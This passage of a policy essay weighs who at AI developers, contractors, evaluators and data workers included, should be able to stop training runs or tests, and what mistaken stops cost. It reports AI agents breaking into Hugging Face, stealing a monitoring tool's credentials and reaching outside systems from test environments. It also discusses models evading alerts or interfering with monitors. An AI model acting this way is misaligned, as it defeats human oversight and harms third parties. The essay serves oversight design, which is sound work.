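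An alert also has to lead to the right decision. On 27 June the alert worked and staff investigated, but the test continued. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses this better than another alarm would, because it makes pausing the default. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

Models may learn to avoid alerts or interfere with them, as the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials suggests. An alert based on an evaluation score will also miss any danger the evaluation doesn't measure. Alerts reach only the staff on call, so everyone else still depends on those staff to recognise what an alert is showing them.

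Representatives on the Nordic model could read every result, with less risk of a leak than sending summaries to everybody. They could also have compared the observations from May and June, and they would be best placed to ask whether a test measured what it was supposed to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that controlling an AI system requires information, authority, independence and time. A policy can easily grant representatives information and authority. Independence is harder to provide if the representatives' managers are also responsible for training the model. Time may be even harder to provide, because a single incident can leave a very large record. Perez cites an independent investigation that counted more than 70,000 messages on the agents' message board. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that investigators needed AI to read the logs,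 and that the AI's analysis was often wrong or missed important details.

Representatives can also be talked out of a correct worry, as the well site leaders on the Deepwater Horizon were. A developer could reduce this risk by having two representatives read a test result separately and write down their views before the people who ran the test explain it.

The last remedy, for missing or late evaluations, requires the least from ordinary staff. A developer would keep a register of every large training run and every model in use, listing the checks its rules require, when each is due, who is responsible and whether it is complete. Any employee could read the register and stop the work if a required check was missing or overdue. The results of the checks would stay restricted.

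A rule like this might have helped at Macondo. BP repeatedly changed its plans for leaving the well, up to the last minute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean did not assess the hazards before making several changes that could weaken the well's barriers. A worker who knew nothing about cement could still have noticed that the plan had changed and asked to see the hazard assessment.

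Misreading is less of a problem here, because a blank entry is easier to interpret than a score. Gaming is a serious problem, because a manager under pressure could run a weak test on time, mark it as complete, or persuade someone to move the deadline. The register should therefore show who changed a requirement and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for such decisions, including any decision to class an incident as minor, which is roughly what happened on 27 June.

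A register also can't show that a rule is missing. OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for tests like the one in July only after the incident, so under its earlier rules the lack of a monitor might not have counted as a gap. And a completed evaluation looks the same in the register whether it was good or bad.

| Remedy | Leaks | Gaming | Misreading | Doubtful evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
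| Summaries to all staff | Likely, unless the company removes details | The author can play down bad news | Likely, because readers don't see the test conditions | Most readers can't tell |
| List of danger signs | Little harm if it leaves out detection methods | Models may learn to avoid the signs | Less likely, because the signs are specific | Useful, because the signs don't depend on a score |
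| Automatic alerts | Few people see the details | Models may hide their activity or interfere with the monitor | Possible, unless a pause is the default | An alert based on a bad score will be wrong too |
| Representatives with full access | Low risk if there are few of them | Managers may influence or overload them | Possible, especially if experts reassure them | Best placed to question the test |
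| Missing or late evaluation | Low risk, because the register contains no results | Managers can run a weak test on time | Unlikely | A bad test still counts as complete |

A combination of remedies could cover most of the gaps, though no single one is enough. The register and the list of danger signs would give everyone grounds for a stop that they can check themselves. Representatives could deal with worries about the results, and alerts would cover the hours when nobody is looking. Summaries are worth adding because they take little effort to produce, but a developer shouldn't rely on them.

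### What an engineer could stop without seeing a score

Suppose an infrastructure engineer keeps the servers running at an AI developer that has such a register. The company has also adopted OpenAI's rule requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for any reinforcement learning run or evaluation in which a model of a certain capability uses tools. The engineer has never seen an evaluation result and doesn't have permission to open one.

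One evening, while moving jobs between groups of machines, the engineer finds a training run in which a model can use tools. According to the register, the model is capable enough to need monitoring, but the entry for the monitor is blank and the monitoring service is receiving nothing from the run. The engineer messages the person in charge of the run, who doesn't answer. The engineer then saves a checkpoint, stops only that run, and records what was missing.

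This stop would be valid even if the model later turned out to be harmless, because the company was running it without a protection that its own rules require. To restart the run, someone has to get the monitor working or show that the rule doesn't apply. If the monitor had been working all along and the register was wrong, the stop was mistaken, but the company has lost only a little computing time and has found an error in its register.

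An engineer could also have valid grounds for a stop from something they see directly, such as a job sending data to an outside address when it is supposed to have no internet access. An overdue evaluation would also justify a stop, but for a long training run the policy would have to define "overdue" in advance, for example by requiring a new evaluation after a set number of weeks or amount of computing. Otherwise the company could always say that the evaluation was coming soon.

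The engineer could also have had grounds to act in July 2026, when OpenAI's package store, which let agents download software, crashed under their traffic. An engineer looking after the store could reasonably have stopped the jobs responsible until somebody explained what the agents were doing there. If the policy had required a written explanation before the tests resumed on 7 July, anyone could have noticed that the explanation was missing. Looking for one might also have led the responders to the team that had seen the messages in May.

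But suppose the engineer hears over lunch that a new model did alarmingly well on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The register shows that every required check is complete and on time, and the engineer has seen none of the danger signs on the list. The rumour may well be true, but the engineer can't tell whether the result is reliable or whether the company has already added safeguards. The engineer also can't stop the model simply because the score is secret, since that would justify stopping almost everything the company does. The engineer should take the rumour to a representative who can read the result and has the power to stop the work.

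## Whether contractors, red-teamers and data workers should hold it

The infrastructure engineer in that example might not be on the developer's payroll. Some developers rent computers from another company, use test environments from outside firms, and hire the people who rate a model's answers through suppliers. Whoever drafts a stop-work policy has to decide whether these outside workers are holders, meaning people entitled to call a stop, and how much each may stop.

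### Why worksites include contractors

A stop-work policy that excluded contractors would cover almost no one on an offshore rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 118 contractors among the 126 people aboard the Deepwater Horizon, including most of those working on the well before the blowout. Contractors worked 54% of BP's 373 million hours in 2013. They are usually the first to encounter a hazard because they do much of the dangerous work.

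Contractors can't always report a hazard to an employee, because sometimes there is no employee on site. In November 2012 an explosion killed three workers on Black Elk Energy's production platform in the Gulf of Mexico. All 24 people aboard worked for one of three contractors. Investigators blamed, among other things, poor procedures for work that produces heat or sparks and a failure to monitor for flammable gas. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement found that the contractors hadn't stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs.

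The federal rule adopted the following year gives contractors the power to stop work, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in 2016 that the regulations still didn't require operators to involve contractors in running the safety system. An operator had to consult "its employees" when it developed or changed its safety programme, but didn't have to consult contractors' staff. The offshore rules in Britain, Norway and Australia do include contractors' staff. In Britain, anyone working on an installation under a contract can nominate and elect safety representatives, regardless of who employs them.

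A contractor in the American position can react to a danger but has no right to help write the procedures meant to prevent it. An AI developer could easily recreate this arrangement by just adding "and contractors" to its stop-work policy. A test supplier's staff would then be allowed to stop a test, but nobody would have asked them which safeguards it needed.

The developer also has to choose how much stopping power to give. The smallest power is to stop one's own task, which is close to a right to refuse. A larger one is to stop the current test or batch of data, including other people's work on it. The largest is to stop a whole training run or release. The offshore rule grants roughly the middle power, while California's refinery rule gives most workers only the smallest. People who can stop more than their own task need to know more about the work outside it.

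### Contractors on the developer's own sites

Contract staff at an AI developer might include the technicians who replace failed chips, network engineers, security guards and agency programmers. Most of them never see a model's answers or evaluation scores, but they do see the cables, doors and access lists. A technician who finds an internet connection on machines that the work order describes as isolated doesn't have to understand the model to recognise a clear breach of a rule.

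Contractors, red-teamers and data workers should have the same power as employees who do the same work, because what people can see is a much better guide to what they should be able to stop than who employs them. If an engineer on the payroll may stop a run because its monitor is missing, it makes little sense to deny that power to an agency engineer with the same access to the register.

These workers' contracts make the power harder to use. A technician at a rented data centre works for a company that has promised to keep the machines running. That company might owe the developer money for an interruption, so its supervisors have a reason to discourage stops. The developer can remove this reason by agreeing that a stop called in good faith doesn't count as a failure of service. But no clause will fully reassure an agency worker whose assignment can end at short notice without explanation.

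A technician who pulls out a cable in a rented data centre might disconnect another customer's service or the system that monitors the developer's agents. The technician should therefore be able to order the stop, but an on-duty engineer should carry it out, as the person in charge does offshore. If no engineer answers, the policy could let the technician disconnect only equipment whose purpose they know.

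### Tests on somebody else's equipment

It is less clear who can stop a test when one company supplies the model and another supplies the environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and entered real organisations' live systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

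At least two organisations could probably have stopped these tests. The company that supplied the environment could presumably have disconnected it from the network, and Anthropic could have cut off the model. The organisations whose systems the models entered could only have defended themselves, as Hugging Face did in July.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its records, so apparently nobody there recognised them at the time. Permission to stop the tests would not have helped people who thought the tests were going normally. An engineer at the environment's supplier may have had the best chance of noticing, because traffic leaving a supposedly closed network is much easier to spot than a strange passage in one of 141,000 transcripts. But when two companies share a test, each can easily assume the other is watching the network.

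The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that losing a critical barrier should justify a stop even if the danger isn't imminent, since several barriers control major hazards and people should act before the last one fails. In these tests the closed network was a critical barrier, so an engineer who found it open could have ended the test without knowing what the model was doing. A mistaken stop would have meant losing one test.

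A developer's contract with a test supplier could therefore let staff at either company end a test if the environment can reach something it shouldn't. They would not need the other company's agreement, but would have to tell it immediately. The contract should also specify who checks the network before each test. This check is more useful than the power to stop a test, because it works even if nobody is watching while the test runs.

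The question is simpler when an outside body runs the whole test, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5 this summer. Its staff could have ended that test without any authority from Anthropic. They couldn't have stopped Anthropic from using other copies of the model, and it isn't obvious that they should have had that power, since a fault in one test may come from the way the testers set it up.

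Individual red-teamers usually see less than an institute does. A developer might give them a few weeks with one version of a model and no information about its training or planned safeguards. They can stop their own sessions, and should be able to stop a shared test if the model starts affecting real systems. A broader power to stop work would be hard to define, because a red-teamer's job is to make the model fail, and if finding a flaw were enough to stop a release, competent red-teamers would stop all of them.

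The developer could instead agree with red-teamers on a short list of findings serious enough to go straight to someone who can hold the release. Confidentiality terms can prevent this, because they may allow a red-teamer to discuss a finding only with the person who hired them, who may also be trying to release the model on time. The agreement should name a second contact outside that person's team and state that speaking to this contact never breaches confidentiality. A red-teamer who hopes for more work might still stay quiet, so the second contact should be able to withhold the red-teamer's name from the person who hired them.

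### The September pledge and the power to halt

Outside evaluators used to see much less than employees did, which was a good reason to limit what they could stop. This began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access much like an employee's.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay announcing Anthropic's promise, gives these evaluators the tasks of verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. It doesn't include stopping work among those tasks. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing a month later, conclude that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Access like an employee's doesn't let evaluators stop work if employees can't do so themselves. But a developer that gave every employee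 stop-work authority would have to say whether its resident evaluators counted as employees for this purpose.

Judging by what has been published so far, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in carrying out the pledge. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may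 say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. Under the earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. The new terms still differ slightly from what the company first announced. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, but a right to remove information is a narrow form of that control.

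METR has since used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. Because METR considered the risk low, it might not have wanted to stop anything. But if it had judged the risk to be high, a November report would have come far too late to affect a decision in July.

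Publication is also weaker when readers can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this in late November, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Her letter also says METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Faster work reduces what an outsider can achieve by publishing afterwards.

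The case for giving resident evaluators some power to stop work is fairly strong. They can read restricted results, they know how evaluations go wrong, and they don't need the next model to succeed. There are also few of them, so they would add few mistaken stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor with authority to stop work, which a laboratory would at first grant by contract. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became legally binding only later.

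SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this kind of arrangement is close to worthless, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of those employees. A stop power granted by contract would be open to the same objections. Gyges is right that a developer could revoke such a power, but the same is true of any power it gives its own staff. If the contract let the evaluator say what had happened, a developer that cancelled the power just after the evaluator used it would at least have to explain itself in public.

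Financial dependence may be the harder problem. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't rely on the company they evaluate for money. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. An evaluator with a contract of that size would have a lot to lose by stopping a release. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a delay might inconvenience its own clients.

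A stop power could also make it less clear who is responsible for safety. Anthropic says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, however many evaluators it invites in. If those evaluators could halt a release and didn't, the company could blame them after an accident, and they would have to judge their own decision in the next review. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board praises British and Norwegian law for giving safety representatives powers without a duty to use them, and an evaluator's contract should do the same.

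Giving outsiders a stop power also gives attackers another organisation to break into. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A developer should accept an evaluator's stop only through a channel that confirms who sent it, never by email alone.

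On balance, resident evaluators should be able to stop a test they are watching, and to hold a training run or a release until the company's senior decision-makers have answered their objection in writing. Holds suit releases well because a release has a date. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the decision to a rocket launch, where the controller asks every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Evaluators could staff one of the stations. A training run has no single moment of launch, so the developer would have to set dates for asking evaluators whether they object.

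Neither developer has offered this, and Amodei seems to prefer that the state have the final power to stop a model. In an earlier essay that The Decoder describes, he called for a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. A developer could dismiss a contractor more easily than an agency, but if it wants an outside check before such a law exists, it will have to grant the power itself.

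### Data workers

Data workers may read more of a model's answers than anyone at the developer, but suppliers tell them very little about the model. Josh Dzieza's *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), an investigation for New York magazine and The Verge, describes people labelling data for projects with meaningless code names, often without knowing which company the work was for or what it would be used to build.

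This makes it hard for them to judge how serious a dangerous answer is. It might come from the next model to be released or from an old version that nobody uses any more, or the developer might have asked for bad answers on purpose to train a model to avoid them. A worker who wanted to stop the training run would be guessing whether it was unsafe.

The best-documented example comes from Kenya. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), published in Time, describes a contract that OpenAI gave to the supplier Sama in late 2021. Workers read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and self-harm, and took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said that the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to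 keep working made them rare.

OpenAI wanted the labels to build a filter that would recognise such material and keep it away from users, so a worker would have been mistaken to stop the batch because it would make the model dangerous, but right to stop because reading it was damaging their health. A policy for data workers has to treat these as separate reasons, and workers shouldn't need to know anything about the model to stop for the sake of their health.

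The power to stop one's own task is therefore the most important for this group. The US federal right to refuse is unlikely to help because its threshold is high. Data workers in other countries depend on the laws of those countries. In practice, the supplier's rules determine whether a worker can skip an item, and those rules can change without notice.

In December 2024, Charles Rollet reported in TechCrunch that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had stopped letting workers who rated Gemini's answers skip questions that needed expertise they didn't have. It told them instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. They could still skip a question if information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Google replied that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and are only useful in aggregate. Even if that is true, a rater may still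 have to assess a medical answer they can't follow.

The exception for harmful content is a sensible start, though it depends on the supplier asking for consent. Varsha Bansal's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), in the Guardian, quotes a rater in Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst". She received distressing material without a warning or consent form. She had about ten minutes for each task, and described anxiety and panic attacks.

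A developer could require its suppliers to protect workers better. Workers should know what kind of material a job involves before they accept it, and should be able to skip any item or leave the project without losing pay or a good rating. Paying by the item undermines this, because someone who skips a disturbing passage loses the money for it. The developer can let workers skip items freely because another worker who has agreed to such material can label them, and no other work stops.

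Stopping a whole batch is a bigger step, but a data worker or supplier can sometimes see good reason for it. In early 2022 Sama began collecting images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal to possess in the United States. Sama told Perrigo that its East African team had raised concerns with its executives straight away, and that it then ended the pilot and cancelled its remaining work for OpenAI. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted the illegal material. The people handling the images didn't need to know anything about the model to see that something was wrong with the instructions.

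After the stop, most of the roughly three dozen people on the text project moved to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling the company that the work had been a way to provide for their families. Workers who lose income because of a batch stop will learn not to call another. The developer should keep paying for the stopped hours while someone checks the instructions, and find the workers other tasks if it cancels the batch.

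Contract workers may doubt that complaining is safe. In September 2025 Bansal reported in Wired that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers complained to the federal labour board that the company had dismissed them unfairly, one after raising pay transparency and the other after speaking up for colleagues. The complaints don't prove retaliation. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. A developer can give the same answer about stop-work authority unless its contract with the supplier includes it. Whistleblower laws don't cover all of these workers either.

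If any data worker could stop a batch, even a low rate of mistaken stops would add up, because a large developer may rely on many thousands of these workers. Somebody paid by a competitor could also join a supplier and halt work repeatedly. But a batch stop disrupts little work, and a supplier could limit the disruption further by letting one worker pause only their own copy of the task, and pausing everyone's copy only when a second worker independently reports the same problem. One report should be enough to pause everyone's copy if the instructions are to collect illegal material.

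Data workers shouldn't be able to stop a training run or a release, because they can't tell which model they are looking at or what safeguards it will have. But they may notice something the developer's tests have missed. If raters in several places find that a model has started helping with requests it refused the week before, someone should investigate before the next release. Each rater may think the change is deliberate, and their supplier may have no reason to pass on what they noticed.

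Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving staff with a safety concern a surrogate, who would argue the case on their behalf and keep their name secret. The process would have to resolve the disagreement instead of just recording it. She wrote this for technical staff at a government-run AI project, but it could also help data workers. A data worker's surrogate could be one of the developer's staff representatives, with access to the evaluation results and the power to hold the release. The worker would only have to describe what they had seen.

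### Which power each group could use well

| Group | What they can see | Their own task | The test or batch in hand | The whole run or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site contractors | Equipment, networks and, in some jobs, the register of checks | Yes | Yes, through the engineer on duty | On the same grounds as employees with the same access |
| Companies that supply test environments | The network and the test's set-up | Yes | Yes, without the developer's agreement | No, but they can report to a representative |
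| Individual red-teamers | One version of a model, for a limited time | Yes | Yes, if the model affects real systems | No, but listed findings go to someone who can hold the release |
| Resident evaluators | Restricted results and internal discussions | Yes | Yes | A hold until senior decision-makers answer in writing |
| Data workers | Many answers, with little information about the model | Yes, without losing pay | Yes, for unlawful or harmful instructions, or when two workers report the same problem | No, but a representative can act for them |

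The UK AI Security Institute doesn't quite fit any row. It can already stop its own tests, and whether it should be able to pause a company's release is for the British government to decide. A developer could still promise to answer the institute's objections before releasing a model, on the same terms it offers resident evaluators.

For the other groups, the developer has to put these powers into contracts, some of which it doesn't negotiate directly. GlobalLogic used subcontractors, and a promise from Google to GlobalLogic would protect the subcontractors' staff only if GlobalLogic passed it on. The developer should require every supplier and subcontractor to pass on such promises, and give workers a way to reach it without going through their employer. It could also let suppliers' staff vote for some of its safety representatives, following the British offshore rule. A representative who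 depended on data workers' votes would have a reason to ask them what they were seeing.

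## How long one person's stop should last and what mistaken stops cost

The more people a developer allows to stop a training run, the more often someone will stop one by mistake. The cost depends mainly on how long each stop lasts. A mistaken stop of an hour costs a large developer very little, but a handful of two-week stops a year could cost it half a billion dollars.

### A protocol for a government project

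Hastings-Woodhouse seems to have written the most detailed proposal so far for letting AI staff stop a run, but it is for a US government project, so a company would have to adapt it.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, any member of the technical staff, however junior, can immediately halt a training run if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk, such as the model trying to break out of its training environment or pursuing undesirable goals by itself. The employee contacts a duty officer, who carries out the stop, and nobody else has to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pausing a run is technically simple and that getting permission would take the time. Senior staff take turns as duty officer and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

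Within an hour of the stop, a written reason for it goes to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior government official hear about it a few hours later. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, and if the matter isn't settled at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume training. The technical team must first present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would be safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that resuming should require more than a simple majority of the board. She also warns against a hasty fix for whatever the employee noticed, because training a model out of one bad behaviour can make it deceptive.

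Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, but it isn't clear what happens if no senior person responds within that hour. The requirement suggests that the run would restart, which would let a manager end a stop by not answering the phone. It would be better to keep the run stopped until a named person decides to restart it, and to limit the delay by always having such a person on duty.

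Hastings-Woodhouse's main worry about her protocol is that someone who wanted to sabotage the project could stop a run and claim to be concerned about safety. Staff could instead ask the compliance or risk-monitoring team for a pause, and the team would have to decide quickly. Whether this would be quick enough depends on how fast a model could get out of control. Some people think an AI system could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, and she doubts that anyone can rule this out in advance. She therefore considers immediate authority for all staff the more cautious choice, and expects the one-hour limit to reduce the risk of sabotage.

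Another weakness of the request system is that the reviewers may be wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, advised against stopping the hacking test whose agents went on to break into Hugging Face. Under a request system, an engineer who disagreed could only have appealed to people who had already decided against stopping the test.

Hastings-Woodhouse also cites stop-work authority as a precedent, but she writes that it isn't in federal law and that any legal right would cover only a person's own duties. She overlooks the US offshore rule, which is a much better precedent for her protocol than the right to refuse.

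In an earlier and much briefer proposal, *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advised developers to consider letting several parties trigger the shutdown of a model already in use. They cited Toyota's cord and Amazon's version, which lets customer-support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. They wanted shutdowns that happen when necessary "but otherwise do not happen", and left open how to divide the authority. This is difficult because giving the power to more people makes both necessary and unnecessary stops more likely.

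### Why one mistaken person is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how a group of well-meaning people can keep making bad decisions if each of them can act alone, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. They imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the group think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Soon everybody knows, so the most optimistic scientist has in effect decided for the whole group.

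The same thing happens in reverse when any one member of a group can block something, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. If thousands of employees can each stop a training run, the one who most overestimates the danger decides whether it continues.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person estimates the value of an action with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly favouring it, the probability that at least one of N people will take it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples p is about 16%, so with four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. The mistakes come only from having several people who can each act on an imperfect judgement, since nobody in the model is selfish, careless or biased towards acting.

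The unilateralist's curse is milder when other people can undo the action, although undoing it takes effort and people who disagree may keep reversing each other's decisions. A one-hour stop with a saved checkpoint is about as easy to undo as an important decision can be.

As a remedy, people can share what they know before they act, leave the decision to a vote or to one person, or discount their own opinion. An employee who is alone in wanting a stop might ask why nobody else has called one, and conclude that the others know something reassuring. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if everyone reasons this way, everyone keeps quiet, and nobody can learn anything from their silence. If people don't talk to each other, the best they can do is act on their worries only some of the time.

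The post's formulas show how much this helps. Suppose 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a run is dangerous, half of all runs are dangerous, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they all act on their own impressions, at least one of them will stop 99% of safe runs. If they all discount their impressions by the amount that is best under the model, each worried person acts only about 15% of the time, and the group stops 43% of safe runs and fails to stop 18% of dangerous ones. If they vote, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time.

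A vote is clearly the best of these methods, but it takes time because 15 people have to consider the evidence. A developer could let one person stop the run while a group considers the evidence and decides whether it stays stopped. The most worried person's decision would then hold for only the first hour or so.

Real people are also less willing to act alone than the people in the model. Bostrom and colleagues accept that when something else already discourages people from acting alone, the curse can bring the number of such actions closer to the right level. At the Richmond refinery, people who thought the job was unsafe kept quiet because everyone else seemed content. Advising employees like these to give more weight to their colleagues' opinions would make them even less likely to speak up. The policy should leave that caution to the people who review the stop.

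### What mistaken stops would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 5,000 employees who can stop work, and each calls an average of one mistaken stop per 1,000 years of work. The developer should expect five mistaken stops a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

Suppose each of these stops halts a very large training run that uses 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each. The idle chips would cost $300,000 an hour. Five one-hour stops a year would cost $1.5 million, and five two-week stops would cost $504 million.

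If the developer also gave the power to 20,000 contractors, it should expect 25 mistaken stops a year and would almost certainly have at least one. The 25 stops would cost a total of $7.5 million if each lasted an hour and $2.52 billion if each lasted two weeks. If all 25 two-week stops halted the same run one after another, the run would be idle for 350 days of the year.

The assumption of 5,000 employees is slightly high for Anthropic, but close enough not to change the argument. Palazzolo's org chart of Anthropic for The Information (2026) gives around 3,000 employees in May, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* uses workforce data to estimate 4,747 in June.

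| Holders | Mistaken stops a year | Chance of at least one | Cost if each lasts an hour | Cost if each lasts two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (The Information's figure) | 3 | 95% | $0.9 million | $302 million |
| 4,747 (Revelio Labs' estimate) | 4.7 | 99% | $1.4 million | $478 million |
| 5,000 (assumed) | 5 | 99% | $1.5 million | $504 million |
| 25,000 (with contractors) | 25 | Almost 100% | $7.5 million | $2.52 billion |

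The price of computing is harder to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's bill for the first six months of the year, which is about $2.06 million an hour. This pays for everything, including answering customers. The assumed $300,000 an hour is about a seventh of the total, which seems reasonable for one very large run. If a stop somehow halted all of Anthropic's computing, five one-hour stops would cost about $10 million and five two-week stops about $3.5 billion. The $10 million is small beside the $16.286 billion of revenue that EconoTimes gives for the same six months.

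A developer can't save much money by returning idle chips. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports that Anthropic had committed to $518 billion of computing, most of which it couldn't cancel. After the company's October filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. But engineers could use some of the idle chips for other work, so the true loss might be smaller than calculated. Most mistaken stops would also affect small experiments, because a developer runs far more of those.

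The calculation leaves out the cost of finishing a model late, which could be larger than the cost of the chips if a competitor releases one first. A one-hour stop hardly matters to a run that takes months, but five two-week stops would delay it by ten weeks, which might matter a great deal.

The least reliable number is the rate of one mistake per holder every 1,000 years, which is a guess. Stops of all kinds were far more common than that on Chevron's well off Newfoundland. If each of 5,000 holders made one mistake every ten years, there would be 500 mistaken stops a year, costing $150 million in total even if each lasted only an hour. A developer with that many mistaken stops should check whether its grounds for a stop are too vague. Mistakes may also come in clusters, but if a rumour leads ten people to call the same stop on the same evening, that stop costs no more than if one person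 had called it.

The harm from mistakenly stopping a model that customers are using should be measured by the effects on the people who rely on it, not by idle computing. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down such a model could cause deaths or serious economic harm in some industries. They list milder measures, such as limiting how many requests the model answers, cutting off its access to other software, or keeping it available only to customers whose safety depends on it. One person's stop on a live service should normally begin with a measure like these, and a full shutdown could follow if the reviewers agree.

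### The chance that somebody acts

Giving many people the power to stop work also has an advantage, because more than one of them may notice the same danger. In the survey of oil and gas workers, people stepped in for 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. If k people see a danger and each independently has a 39% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.61^k, which is 39% for one person, 77% for three and 92% for five. If nobody sees the danger, the chance is zero, however many people hold the power.

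These figures are probably too optimistic, because people who see the same danger don't decide independently. They hear the same reassuring explanation, lack the same facts and watch each other's reactions. Each may also assume that somebody else will call the stop. In the worst case, all five follow one respected colleague, and the chance that anyone acts is still only 39%.

The rate may also be lower than 39% for a decision about a whole process. Even if each person had a 10% chance of acting, at least one of five people deciding independently would stop the work 41% of the time.

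Mistaken stops increase with the number of people who hold the power, but the chance of catching a danger increases only with the number who can see it. Suppose three people at a company of 5,000 can see a worrying result. Giving the power to another 20,000 people who can't see it would add 20 mistaken stops a year without making a justified stop more likely. The developer would do better to show the result to two more people who understand it. This is also a good reason not to let data workers stop a whole training run.

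Restricting the power further, to people who see evaluation results, would be a mistake because nobody can know beforehand who will notice the next problem. An infrastructure engineer may be the only person to see that a monitor is missing. Including more people would lead to more mistaken stops, but these cost little if each lasts an hour. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and at the assumed price a pause of that length costs about $101 million for one large run. Preventing one such pause every 67 years would cover the cost of five mistaken one-hour stops a year.

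### Who should restart the work

Under the US offshore rule, the one person with ultimate work authority decides when work restarts. This is quick, but at an AI developer one person may not understand both the model and the system it runs on.

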